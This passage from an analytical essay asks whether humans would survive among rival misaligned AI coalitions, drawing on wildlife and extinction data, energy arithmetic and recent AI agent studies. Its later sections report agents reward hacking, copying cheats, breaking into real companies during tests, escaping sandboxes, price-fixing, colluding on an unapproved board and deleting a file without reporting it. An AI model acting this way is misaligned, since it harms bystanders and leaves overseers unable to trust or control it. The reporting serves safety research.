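or about 1.9 per cent. Roughly 95 per cent of that risk comes from a kind of war that no animal has ever lived through. Studying more African parks would make the 0.1 per cent figure more reliable, but it would barely change the total.

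### How the herds came back

Wildlife can recover from severe losses. *War-induced collapse and asymmetric recovery of large-mammal populations in Gorongosa National Park* (Stalmans, Massad and colleagues, 2019) compares aerial counts from before and after Mozambique's civil war (1977 to 1992). In the part of the park studied, nine species of large plant-eaters together weighed about 9,300 kilograms per square kilometre before the war, and 96 per cent less at the first counts after it. Elephants, hippos and zebras had declined by 93 to 97 per cent, and buffalo and wildebeest by more than 99 per cent.

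By 2018 the total was back to about 95 per cent of its pre-war level, but the mix of animals had changed. Waterbuck, a mid-sized antelope, had risen from about 4 per cent of the weight before the war to more than 74 per cent. More of them may have survived because their floodplain is hard to reach for much of the year and has few trees on which to set snares. Zebras were still below 2 per cent of their pre-war numbers. If humanity recovered as unevenly, its total population could look healthy even though some peoples had almost disappeared.

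Peace alone did not bring the herds back, because hunting continued after 1992. The recovery sped up only after 2004, when Mozambique's government and an American foundation began to rebuild the park and enforce its rules again. Outside the park, where hunting remained intense and farms had replaced much of the habitat, antelopes were still scarce and larger animals had almost disappeared. Inside the protected park, the herds regrew mostly on their own. The park brought in only 465 animals from elsewhere, none of them waterbuck.

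The people who restored Gorongosa wanted the animals back. AIs that didn't care about humans would have no such wish, and a coalition that had taken farmland during a war might keep it. But human survivors could manage their own recovery, replanting fields and repairing wells, as long as the AIs left them the land.

People also breed much more slowly than antelopes. If a war left 4 per cent of humanity alive and the survivors increased by 3 per cent a year, which is fast for a human population, they would need about 109 years to regain their old numbers. In a stable order with such a war every two centuries, they would have time to recover. With one every fifty years, each war would begin with about 18 per cent as many people as the one before. A population of eight billion would be reduced to one or two people by the twelfth war, 550 years after the first.

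## If the AIs kept the peace, would humans be left enough to live on?

Even without a war, humans could lose the resources they live on. People have pushed thousands of species towards extinction in peacetime, mostly without meaning to, by using those species' land and water for other purposes. Even if the five coalitions never fought, the schoolteacher in Porto could lose her food supply to a building project.

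### Snails in the way

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) publishes the Red List, the standard register of species at risk. Fräßdorf (2026), in *2026: IUCN lists 15 more animal species as extinct*, reports that the July 2026 edition listed 49,505 of the 175,909 assessed species, or 28 per cent, as threatened. Biologists have assessed fewer than a tenth of the species they have named, so the share for all life could be quite different. They have assessed every known bird, and IUCN's *Arctic seals threatened by climate change, birds decline globally* (2025) reports that 11.5 per cent of bird species are threatened and 61 per cent are in decline. The most common cause is habitat loss or damage, mainly from farming and logging.

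Stolte (2025), in *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*, describes an analysis by the biologists Kristen Saban and John Wiens of 912 species that died out in the last 500 years. Most lived on islands, where the usual cause was rats, pigs, goats and other species that people had brought with them, rather than habitat loss. Most species at risk today live on mainlands and are losing their habitat. Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues (2022), in *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss*, compared causes of biodiversity loss across 163 studies and found that changes in the use of land and sea did the most damage overall. On land, these changes clearly did more damage than hunting, logging and other direct exploitation, but in the oceans exploitation did the most.

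People can drive a species extinct without meaning to, as some of the newest entries on the Red List show. A freshwater snail near Barcelona probably lost its only habitat to the port, industry and building work for the 1992 Olympics. Another snail lived only in a warm lake in Romania, which dried up in 2014 because people had pumped out too much groundwater. The last one in captivity died two years later.

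### Bees, jellyfish and plankton

Some optimists about misaligned AI argue that creatures in nature with clashing goals seldom destroy one another and usually settle into mutual benefit, avoidance or indifference. People look after bees because bees pollinate crops, swim away from jellyfish because that is easier than exterminating them, and ignore most plankton. Greater ability makes it easier to destroy a rival, but also easier to avoid the rival or work with it. The optimists therefore see no reason to expect destruction to be more common between AIs and humans than it is in nature.

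The extinction record gives them some support. The 912 extinct species that Saban and Wiens studied are less than 0.05 per cent of the nearly two million species in their data, though many others must have vanished before anyone described them. *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated* (Wiens and Saban, 2025) reports that only 102 genera, or groups of closely related species, were lost in five centuries.

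But most species have survived alongside people partly because people didn't want the places where they live, or couldn't reach them. A better test is what happens when that changes, as it is now for the molluscs that live only around hot springs on the ocean floor, up to 5,000 metres down. People were harmless to these animals only because they couldn't get there. Better technology now lets people reach the springs, and mining companies want the copper, gold and silver there. Senckenberg's *62% of Hydrothermal Vent Molluscs Now Threatened by Deep-Sea Mining* (2026) reports that this puts 62 per cent of the species at risk, although governments are still negotiating the rules for commercial mining.

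AIs could use deserts, seabeds and the sky, so their plans might overlap with human needs almost everywhere. Bees are safe from humans because they are useful, and jellyfish are safe partly because they sting, but humans may be neither useful to AIs nor able to do them any harm they would notice. Humans would then have to rely on the AIs' indifference, which would protect them only as long as the AIs wanted little or found what they wanted elsewhere.

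### How fast the heat would build up

People use about 20 terawatts of power, counting all fuels and electricity, while the Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight. Each square metre facing the Sun receives about 1,361 watts, or 174,000 terawatts for the whole planet, and clouds, ice and bare ground reflect about 30 per cent of that.

Nearly all the power that an economy uses ends up as heat. At present this waste heat is less than a fiftieth of 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight. It would reach 1 per cent when power use was 61 times as high as today, and if use grows by a fraction *g* each year, that takes

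ln 61 / ln(1 + *g*)

years.

| Yearly growth in power use | Years until waste heat is 1% of absorbed sunlight | Years until it is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 139 | 217 |
| 10% | 43 | 67 |
| 30% | 16 | 24 |

The planet would then warm until it gave off as much heat as it took in. A body's radiation rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so to shed 1 per cent more heat, the planet would have to warm by only a quarter of 1 per cent, or about 0.7°C at the surface. The actual warming would be greater, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight. Waste heat equal to 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight is about 2.4 watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds a little under 4 watts per square metre and eventually warms the planet by about 3°C, so the waste heat would cause nearly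 2°C of warming, on top of any from greenhouse gases.

Humanity could survive that. But at 10 per cent, the planet would warm by 7°C before these feedbacks and perhaps 20°C with them, and much of the world would become too hot to farm or even go outdoors. At 30 per cent annual growth, AIs would get from the first level to 10 per cent in under nine years.

Solar panels on the ground largely avoid this problem, because they use sunlight that the Earth would mostly have absorbed anyway. But at 10 watts per square metre, generating 1,220 terawatts would take 122 million square kilometres of panels, about four-fifths of all the land on Earth. People have already significantly altered about three-quarters of the land, according to *What is the evidence on indirect drivers of biodiversity loss worldwide?*, but most of it can still grow something. With growth on this scale, the teacher would lose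 her climate if the power came from fusion reactors, or her olive grove if it came from panels.

The coalitions might agree to limit the heat, because machines are harder to cool in hot air. They would need a common rule, since each would keep all the output of a new reactor and bear only part of the harm. But they would choose the limit to suit machines, and engineers can build equipment that runs day and night in air at 50°C, a temperature that would kill most people who couldn't escape it.

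Moving industry into space would solve the heat problem, since a factory in orbit sheds its heat without warming the Earth. AIs might want to go there anyway for the constant sunlight, but they would have to do it in time. At 10 per cent growth, they would have four decades to make launches cheap before waste heat reached 1 per cent. At 30 per cent, they would have sixteen years, and building on the ground might still be cheaper for most of that time.

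Growth would continue beyond the Earth. The Sun gives off about 380 trillion terawatts. An economy that started by using 20 terawatts and increased its use by 10 per cent a year would need all of the Sun's output after about 320 years. At 30 per cent a year, it would take about 117 years. People might have to ask AIs to leave them some sunlight long before then.

### Seventy-seven dollars

Leaving humans enough to live on sounds like a modest request. If AIs surrounded the Sun with collectors, an arrangement known as a Dyson sphere, they could leave a gap for the Earth and lose about one part in 2.2 billion of its light.

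Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, argues that even if AIs could easily spare the sunlight that reaches Earth, they would do so only if they wanted to. Earth's share of the Sun's output is equivalent to $77 of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault can easily afford to give someone $77, but he doesn't do it just because they would like it. Yudkowsky adds that trade wouldn't help humans much either, because AIs could get what humans offer for less elsewhere, just as Arnault wouldn't pay $77 for a biscuit that other shops sell for less.

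Yudkowsky adds that if an AI did care about people, the size of the Sun would hardly matter. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone alive needs about 800 gigawatts, less than a hundred-thousandth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Growing food takes far more power, but still only a small part of the sunlight that reaches the planet.

Yudkowsky's short explanation for why AIs would take even the last half-billionth of the Sun's light, the share that reaches Earth, is that developers don't stop at unambitious AIs. If an AI escaped to the woods with a single solar panel and bothered nobody, its makers would call it a failure and build another. In a multipolar order, even if most AIs were content with what they had, one ambitious coalition could still take that light unless the others objected.

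Besides sunlight, AIs might want the Earth's material, which makes up about half the rock and metal in the four inner planets. *On Eating the Sun* describes the Sun itself as the best nearby material for computers, because the physical limit on a computer's speed depends on its energy, most of which is in its mass. If AIs took the Sun apart, they would have to supply people with light and warmth some other way, since leaving a gap for sunlight would no longer be enough.

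The sunlight argument is weakest at the beginning. AIs that owned the solar system could spare the Earth by giving up almost none of their resources, but at first the Earth would be nearly all they had. Humans would have to survive for decades until the AIs had expanded far enough beyond it for the argument to apply.

Critics of Yudkowsky answer that AIs wouldn't need to be generous, because compromise usually involves smaller losses than conflict. Billionaires pay their workers far more than $77, and countries with no army live safely beside great powers. This argument is stronger than it may seem. Someone with Arnault's fortune wouldn't start a lawsuit over $77, because the trouble would outweigh the gain. Similarly, if shading the Earth would increase the AIs' energy supply by only one part in 2.2 billion, people wouldn't have to be able to win a war to prevent it. They would only have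 to be able to cause the AIs a larger loss than that.

AIs could shade the Earth without a fight by building solar collectors near the Sun, where people couldn't reach them. The collectors' waste heat might keep the Earth warm, but it would be infrared, which crops can't grow on. Workers and small countries can protect themselves better than humans could in that position. A worker can take a job with someone else, and Iceland has no army but belongs to NATO. Humans might likewise need an AI ally that other AIs didn't want to offend.

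### One AI that cared

Late in the expansion, a coalition of AIs that wanted people to live wouldn't have to be large. Even with only a millionth of all AI wealth, it could buy the Earth's sunlight at cost for about 0.05 per cent of its income. If the coalition owned the reserve, humans could be protected even if AI property law excluded them, because a rival that took the reserve would be robbing another AI.

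Early on, a patron would pay more, and caring for humans might slow its growth. Suppose each of the five coalitions starts with a fifth of AI wealth and earns 30 per cent a year, and the four that aren't patrons reinvest all their earnings.

| What the patron spends on humans | Its share of AI wealth after 100 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% of its income every year | 19.6% |
| 1% of its income every year | 16.6% |
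| 10% of its income every year | 2.4% |
| A fixed sum, equal to 10% of its income in the first year | 18.4% |

A patron that always spent a tenth of its income on people would shrink to a minor power. If it instead spent a fixed sum each year, equal to a tenth of its initial income, it would end up only a tenth poorer than if it had spent nothing, because its income would soon dwarf that sum. Feeding people costs roughly the same each year if their numbers don't grow, but the rent on their land may rise as fast as the economy. A patron would therefore do best to buy the reserve outright at the start, even though it would have the least money to spare then.

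An AI that supports people might abandon them if it would otherwise fall behind in a race to control everything. In a stable order, supporting them would only shrink its share of resources, for example from 20 per cent of the solar system to 18.4 per cent. That is a real loss, but an AI could accept it without caring very much about people.

People might also earn protection by helping one side win a dispute between nearly equal AIs. Suppose the coalitions form two blocs that each own 47.5 per cent of the world's wealth, humans own the other 5 per cent, and a bloc's chance of winning a dispute equals its side's share of the wealth on both sides. Human support would raise one bloc's chance from 50 to 52.5 per cent. If the dispute was over the Moon's minerals, that increase would be worth a good deal more to the bloc than some farmland. But if the human share of wealth fell to 0.001 per cent,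 human support would add only 0.0005 percentage points, and a bloc could probably get more by winning over one small AI. Supporting one bloc would also give the other a new reason to want humans to own nothing.

Rivals could also threaten people to put pressure on the patron, even in peacetime. Suppose a rival owns the collectors between the Earth and the Sun, and the patron holds a fifth of all AI wealth and would give up a tenth of its share to keep people alive. Leaving a gap for sunlight would cost the rival less than half a billionth of all AI wealth, so any price between that and 2 per cent would leave both better off than no deal. If they agreed on the midpoint, the patron would pay about 1 per cent, or 22 million times what the gap costs the rival. The rival could also ask for more the following year. If the patron refused, people would lose their harvest because of a dispute between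 two AIs.

Coalitions that shared a law might well ban this kind of extortion, since each would have something a rival could threaten. The ban would be harder to enforce if the rival could claim it was just building on its own property.

An AI that wanted humans gone could also bid against the patron for the Earth, and indifferent AIs would sell to whichever offered more. One patron would probably be enough to keep humanity alive if it acted early, stayed solvent and lived among AIs that respected its property. If any of these failed, a second patron would be worth having.

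### What a reserve is worth

Reserves do protect species. One snail from deep-sea vents lives only in a Pacific wildlife refuge where mining is illegal, and Senckenberg notes that the Red List puts it in the safest category. More than thirty other deep-sea species are out of danger for the same reason. Green turtle numbers have risen by about 28 per cent since the 1970s, after decades of people guarding nesting beaches and changing fishing nets, although IUCN says they remain far below their level before European colonisation.

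A species can recover under human protection and still have little habitat or security. The numbat, a small Australian marsupial, numbered about 300 in the late 1970s. Fräßdorf reports that fenced reserves, a breeding programme at Perth Zoo and the control of foxes and cats have since raised the number to between 2,000 and 3,000, and that the IUCN no longer lists the species as threatened. But numbats occupy about 0.04 per cent of their original range, and they could quickly decline again if people stopped controlling the foxes and cats.

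The same fraction of the world's land outside Antarctica would be about 54,000 square kilometres, roughly three-fifths the size of Portugal. At today's average density, it would hold a little over three million people. Conservationists mostly count species and populations, so a patron could call this a conservation success even if the other 99.96 per cent of humanity disappeared, because the species would be safe.

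Pets usually fare better than wild animals as individuals. A well-loved cat has food, warmth and a vet, and most owners would go to some trouble to save its life. But they also decide whether it can have kittens or go outside, and when to end its life, and they may give it away when they move house. The cat has no say in these decisions, and even a kind owner may make them to suit other plans.

An AI more devoted to humans wouldn't necessarily be better for them. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines humans who exist to serve ants, to show how hard it would be to instruct an AI far cleverer than its makers. In one story, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside the colonies. In another, the humans are allowed to do only what ants can understand, so they lead infected ants away from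 the nest but can't use a fungicide, and many colonies die.

The most successful guardians in the stories treat the ant hill as sacred. They fill the galaxy with laboratories to keep it safe, watch for new diseases and plan to move the Earth away from the ageing Sun. But they never take the ants into space or change the design of a nest, because that would violate what they are protecting. Conitzer wonders whether the ants might have liked to settle other planets, even in slightly different nests. An AI patron like this could preserve Porto perfectly, with the teacher's great-grandchildren still pruning the same olive trees, but never let them build anything it didn't recognise as human.

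Unlike numbats and cats, people can say what they want and run a place for themselves. A patron worried that it might lose its fortune or its interest in people could sign the reserve over to them while it was still strong enough to make the other coalitions recognise the deed. If AI law didn't allow humans to own land, the patron could instead put the reserve in a trust, with several AIs as trustees who had no power to sell it.

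## Do present AI systems respect rules, property and third parties?

A trust for humans would last only as long as its trustees kept their word. Nobody can yet observe AIs that rule a world, but developers already let AI agents, language models that carry out long tasks on their own, work with real tools and with one another. Tests from the past two years give some evidence of how these agents treat rules, strangers and the people they deal with. This is only indirect evidence about the five coalitions, because today's agents work for people, own nothing and run on computers that people can switch off.

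### Cheating when it pays

An AI agent can sometimes get a good score by fooling whatever checks its work, which researchers call reward hacking. Gray Swan, a safety-testing company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents do this on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

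| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four models that anyone can download | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The figures are rough, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. But the gap between the highest and lowest rates is far too wide to be chance, and even models from the same company can differ widely. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. A model's readiness to cheat therefore seems to depend heavily on how developers build and train it, rather than being inherent to AI.

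That is encouraging while people train AIs. In a multipolar order, AIs would train their successors, and they would have good reason to remove the kinds of cheating that hurt AIs. In one of Gray Swan's runs, an agent that was asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report it. A coalition of AIs would want to correct that behavior if the file belonged to a valued partner, but might not if it belonged to an ordinary person.

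Even the best score leaves some risk where many tasks offer a temptation to cheat. An agent that cheats on 0.8 per cent of such tasks has about a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once in a hundred of them. Human bystanders would depend on many AIs repeatedly resisting small temptations.

Clear rules and threats reduce cheating by AI models but don't eliminate it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. With no rule against cheating, the models cheated 33 per cent of the time. When the instructions listed the forbidden tricks and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5 per cent. Even then, eight models still passed tasks by cheating, four cheated more than before, and the cheating shifted from looking up answers online to probing the systems running the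 test.

Some models also don't seem to think they have done anything wrong when they cheat. The UK AI Security Institute tested five models without ever prompting them to cheat, and counted a model as cheating if it left the scope of its task or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five cheated, and when asked about it afterwards they called it wrong less than half the time.

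Assadi's argument depends on agents taking a robbery as a warning about the robber. The finding that fits this worst is that agents mostly copy the cheating they see. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94 per cent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Punishment didn't eliminate the effect, since 34 per cent cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw. On a new problem, 70 per cent of agents cheated if they had earlier seen a successful cheat, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen nothing. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

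This looks much more like Filan's worry that the first robbery would make the next one easier. But copying a trick on a test is not theft, and there was no victim whose fate the copier might one day share. Assadi's AIs hold back because they own things, whereas the agents in these experiments owned nothing and so had no savings to lose if trust broke down.

Researchers could run an experiment in which agents have computing budgets that carry over from round to round, better models regularly replace old ones, and some owners, both humans and retired models, live on their budgets without working. Suppose the working agents then voted to seize the humans' budgets. If Assadi is right, the other agents should start hiding their budgets, refusing to lend or demanding more pay. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the farmer and his hen, they should keep dealing with one another as before. Repeating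 the experiment with retired models as the victims would show how sharply the agents distinguish between them and humans.

### Strangers in the way

In the summer of 2026 several developers discovered that their models had broken into real companies during security tests. OpenAI was the first to disclose a case, on 21 July. Anthropic then searched its own records and described three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September it added a fourth, which its first search had missed, and reported that a wider scan of about 481 million transcripts had found no others as serious.

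All four happened in exercises in which the model had to break into a practice machine to find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but the testing company, Irregular, had mistakenly left the machines connected. The instructions also didn't say which systems were off limits.

Outsiders suffered real but limited losses. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one with nearly the same name. It took passwords and several hundred rows of data, and deleted a user's account. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security firm about which the model had no prior information, and the model then entered the firm's database. A research model broke into a third company's application. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into an outsider's machine,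 changed its settings and read one person's private information. When Anthropic reported the first three incidents, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

Google's and Meta's cases both involved the testing company Irregular. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reports that Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, and that Google says the model stopped each time it identified the company as real. According to Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), Meta's Muse Spark broke into one company and reportedly changed that company's internal system. Meta and Irregular blamed a misconfiguration.

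Anthropic at first gave a similar explanation, calling its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. It changed its view after a longer investigation. In its September assessment, Anthropic still accepted that a properly sealed test would have prevented the harm, but it also blamed the models for recklessness and biased reasoning, saying they interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. Mythos 5 kept concluding that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, without the earlier context, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

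Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It identified its target as a real company but, without checking, treated attacking the company as a permitted part of the exercise. Anthropic reran the model from points partway through the incident, adding a different piece of information each time.

| What Anthropic added | How often the model still acted against the company |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was real and years old | 67% |
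| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the model's operator forbidding access | 0% |

Telling the model more about the victim made almost no difference, but telling it that it lacked permission made a large one. This supports Hanson's view that law matters more than values, at least for this one model. The source of the rule also mattered. The company's notice usually worked, but only an instruction from the model's own operator worked every time. In a multipolar order, the operator would be an AI coalition, which might have no reason to give that instruction.

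These incidents are the closest thing so far to collateral damage from AIs pursuing something else. The companies were harmed because they had the wrong name, installed the wrong software or happened to be reachable, not because they were rivals or targets of any plan. A war between coalitions would put many more people in that position, and its planners would be less likely to apologise and help repair the damage.

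Four incidents are too few to show how often agents would do such things, because few of the 481 million transcripts gave a model both the chance and a reason to attack anyone. In simulated versions of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns that these rates are probably too high, because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model's output also correctly described some part of the situation as fake.

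Single cases of good behaviour are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's research model stopped its attack once it recognised a real company, which looked reassuring in July. When Anthropic reran the model from that moment, it backed off only about 5 per cent of the time. The three stops in Google's cases may have been more dependable, but outsiders can't tell from those alone.

The AIs of a multipolar order could behave better or worse than these models. These models had instructions to break into something, which is an unusual job, and Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its impossible task eight times, but a fault in the test kept it going. Newer models also did better in several of Anthropic's tests. In simulated coding work, Mythos 5 tried to break out of its permitted environment in 59 per cent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. But Anthropic improved its models because people had complained or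 might complain. Its models run on computers and electricity that people provide, and it can retrain or withdraw any model that causes trouble. Misaligned AIs in charge of their own training would face none of that pressure from humans.

Bystanders' safety depends on how much an AI would give up to avoid hurting them. An experiment could measure this by giving an agent a budget and a construction job with two routes, the cheaper of which ruins a stranger's property. The instructions would not mention the stranger. Researchers could raise the price of the harmless route until the agent stopped choosing it, which would show how much the agent would spend to protect the property. They could then test whether that amount changed when the owner was a human, an AI or a partner the agent might deal with again. Models behave worse when they treat a scenario as unreal, so the property would have to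 be real, perhaps small sums of money belonging to volunteers who had agreed to the risk.

### A taste for machine-written prose

People who want to sell or rent things to AIs also need AIs to deal with them fairly. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, tested this with a method from research on job discrimination, in which employers receive identical applications under different names. They took 109 products from a shopping site, paired each seller's own description with one written by a language model, and asked other models which product a client should buy. They did the same with the abstracts of 100 scientific papers.

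The final version, published in PNAS in 2025, used five models as both writers and judges and added 250 film summaries. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) recalculated the PNAS results from the raw counts. The five models chose products with GPT-4's descriptions 77 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for human judges.

Human judges are important here because AI might simply write better, which could explain why the models preferred AI-written abstracts of scientific papers. In the first version of the study, people also tended to prefer GPT-4's abstracts, and Laurito and colleagues called the evidence of discrimination there inconclusive. For products, people preferred the human-written descriptions, so the models' preference looks more like a bias. The comparison is limited, since the first human judges were a small group of research assistants.

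If this bias led AI buyers to choose the machine-written offer 80 per cent of the time, a person who wrote her own would make one sale for every four that an otherwise identical competitor made. She could have a model write the offer, but Laurito and colleagues compare the cost to a tax on taking part in the market, and warn that people could be shut out if the best models worked only for AI traders. The teacher could probably afford an advertisement for her olive grove, but her difficulty as a trading partner is that her labour is worth at most 2 cents an hour, however well she describes it.

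Żatuchin tested whether the models preferred machine-written text in general or their own in particular. Across 21,828 choices, a model picked its own text only about 2 percentage points more often than the general pattern predicted, which could easily be chance. The study would almost certainly have detected a 5-point advantage, so any preference for a model's own text is small compared with the preference for machine-written text that all five models share.

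This has some bearing on whether AIs could keep property law for themselves. If each model had preferred its own text, it would be easier to imagine AIs splitting into rival camps, as Assadi expects. Instead, the models shared a preference for machine-written text, which separates AIs from humans. But this is a preference about style in models that are now old, and it could arise without any model identifying the author or favouring text because an AI wrote it. It is very weak evidence that AIs would share an interest in robbing people.

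Humans could also lose out because they are slow. In Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market that Microsoft released in 2025, some AI agents buy for customers and others sell for businesses. The buying agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying quickly helped a seller 10 to 30 times as much as making a better offer. A person who took an hour to reply would lose most of her customers to AI sellers, even if the buying agents weren't biased against humans.

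There are also signs that AIs will cooperate with one another in ways that people have forbidden. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 talked itself into price-fixing in a business test, after earlier describing the practice as unethical. Faisal reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to fool their test's automatic scorer. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents helped one another with tasks without OpenAI's knowledge, before the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

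Those agents came from one developer and had the same goal, so they didn't have to overcome the distrust that would divide five rival coalitions. Agents also don't always accept such an invitation. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the same attack, in which a model could find notes from other agents explaining how to carry it out. None of the eight ordinary models tested attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to be more likely to cheat attacked it in 38 per cent of runs.

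Human bystanders would need AIs to cooperate at least in looking after the air, water and soil that everyone shares. In GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, groups of AI agents share a resource such as a fishery, which recovers if they take little and collapses if they take too much. Even the best model kept the resource from collapsing in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Models have improved a lot since then and would probably do better now. However, the GovSim agents needed the resource they shared, whereas powerful AIs might not need a climate that people can live in.

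None of these studies separates a dislike of dealing with humans from a preference for polished prose or quick replies. To separate them, researchers could have one model write every offer, send all replies at the same speed, and change only whether the buyer believes the seller is a person or an AI. They could then let the agents rewrite the market's rules between rounds, including the rule on who may own a stall. An AI that readily buys from humans might still vote to take their stalls away, and no published experiment has yet tested this.
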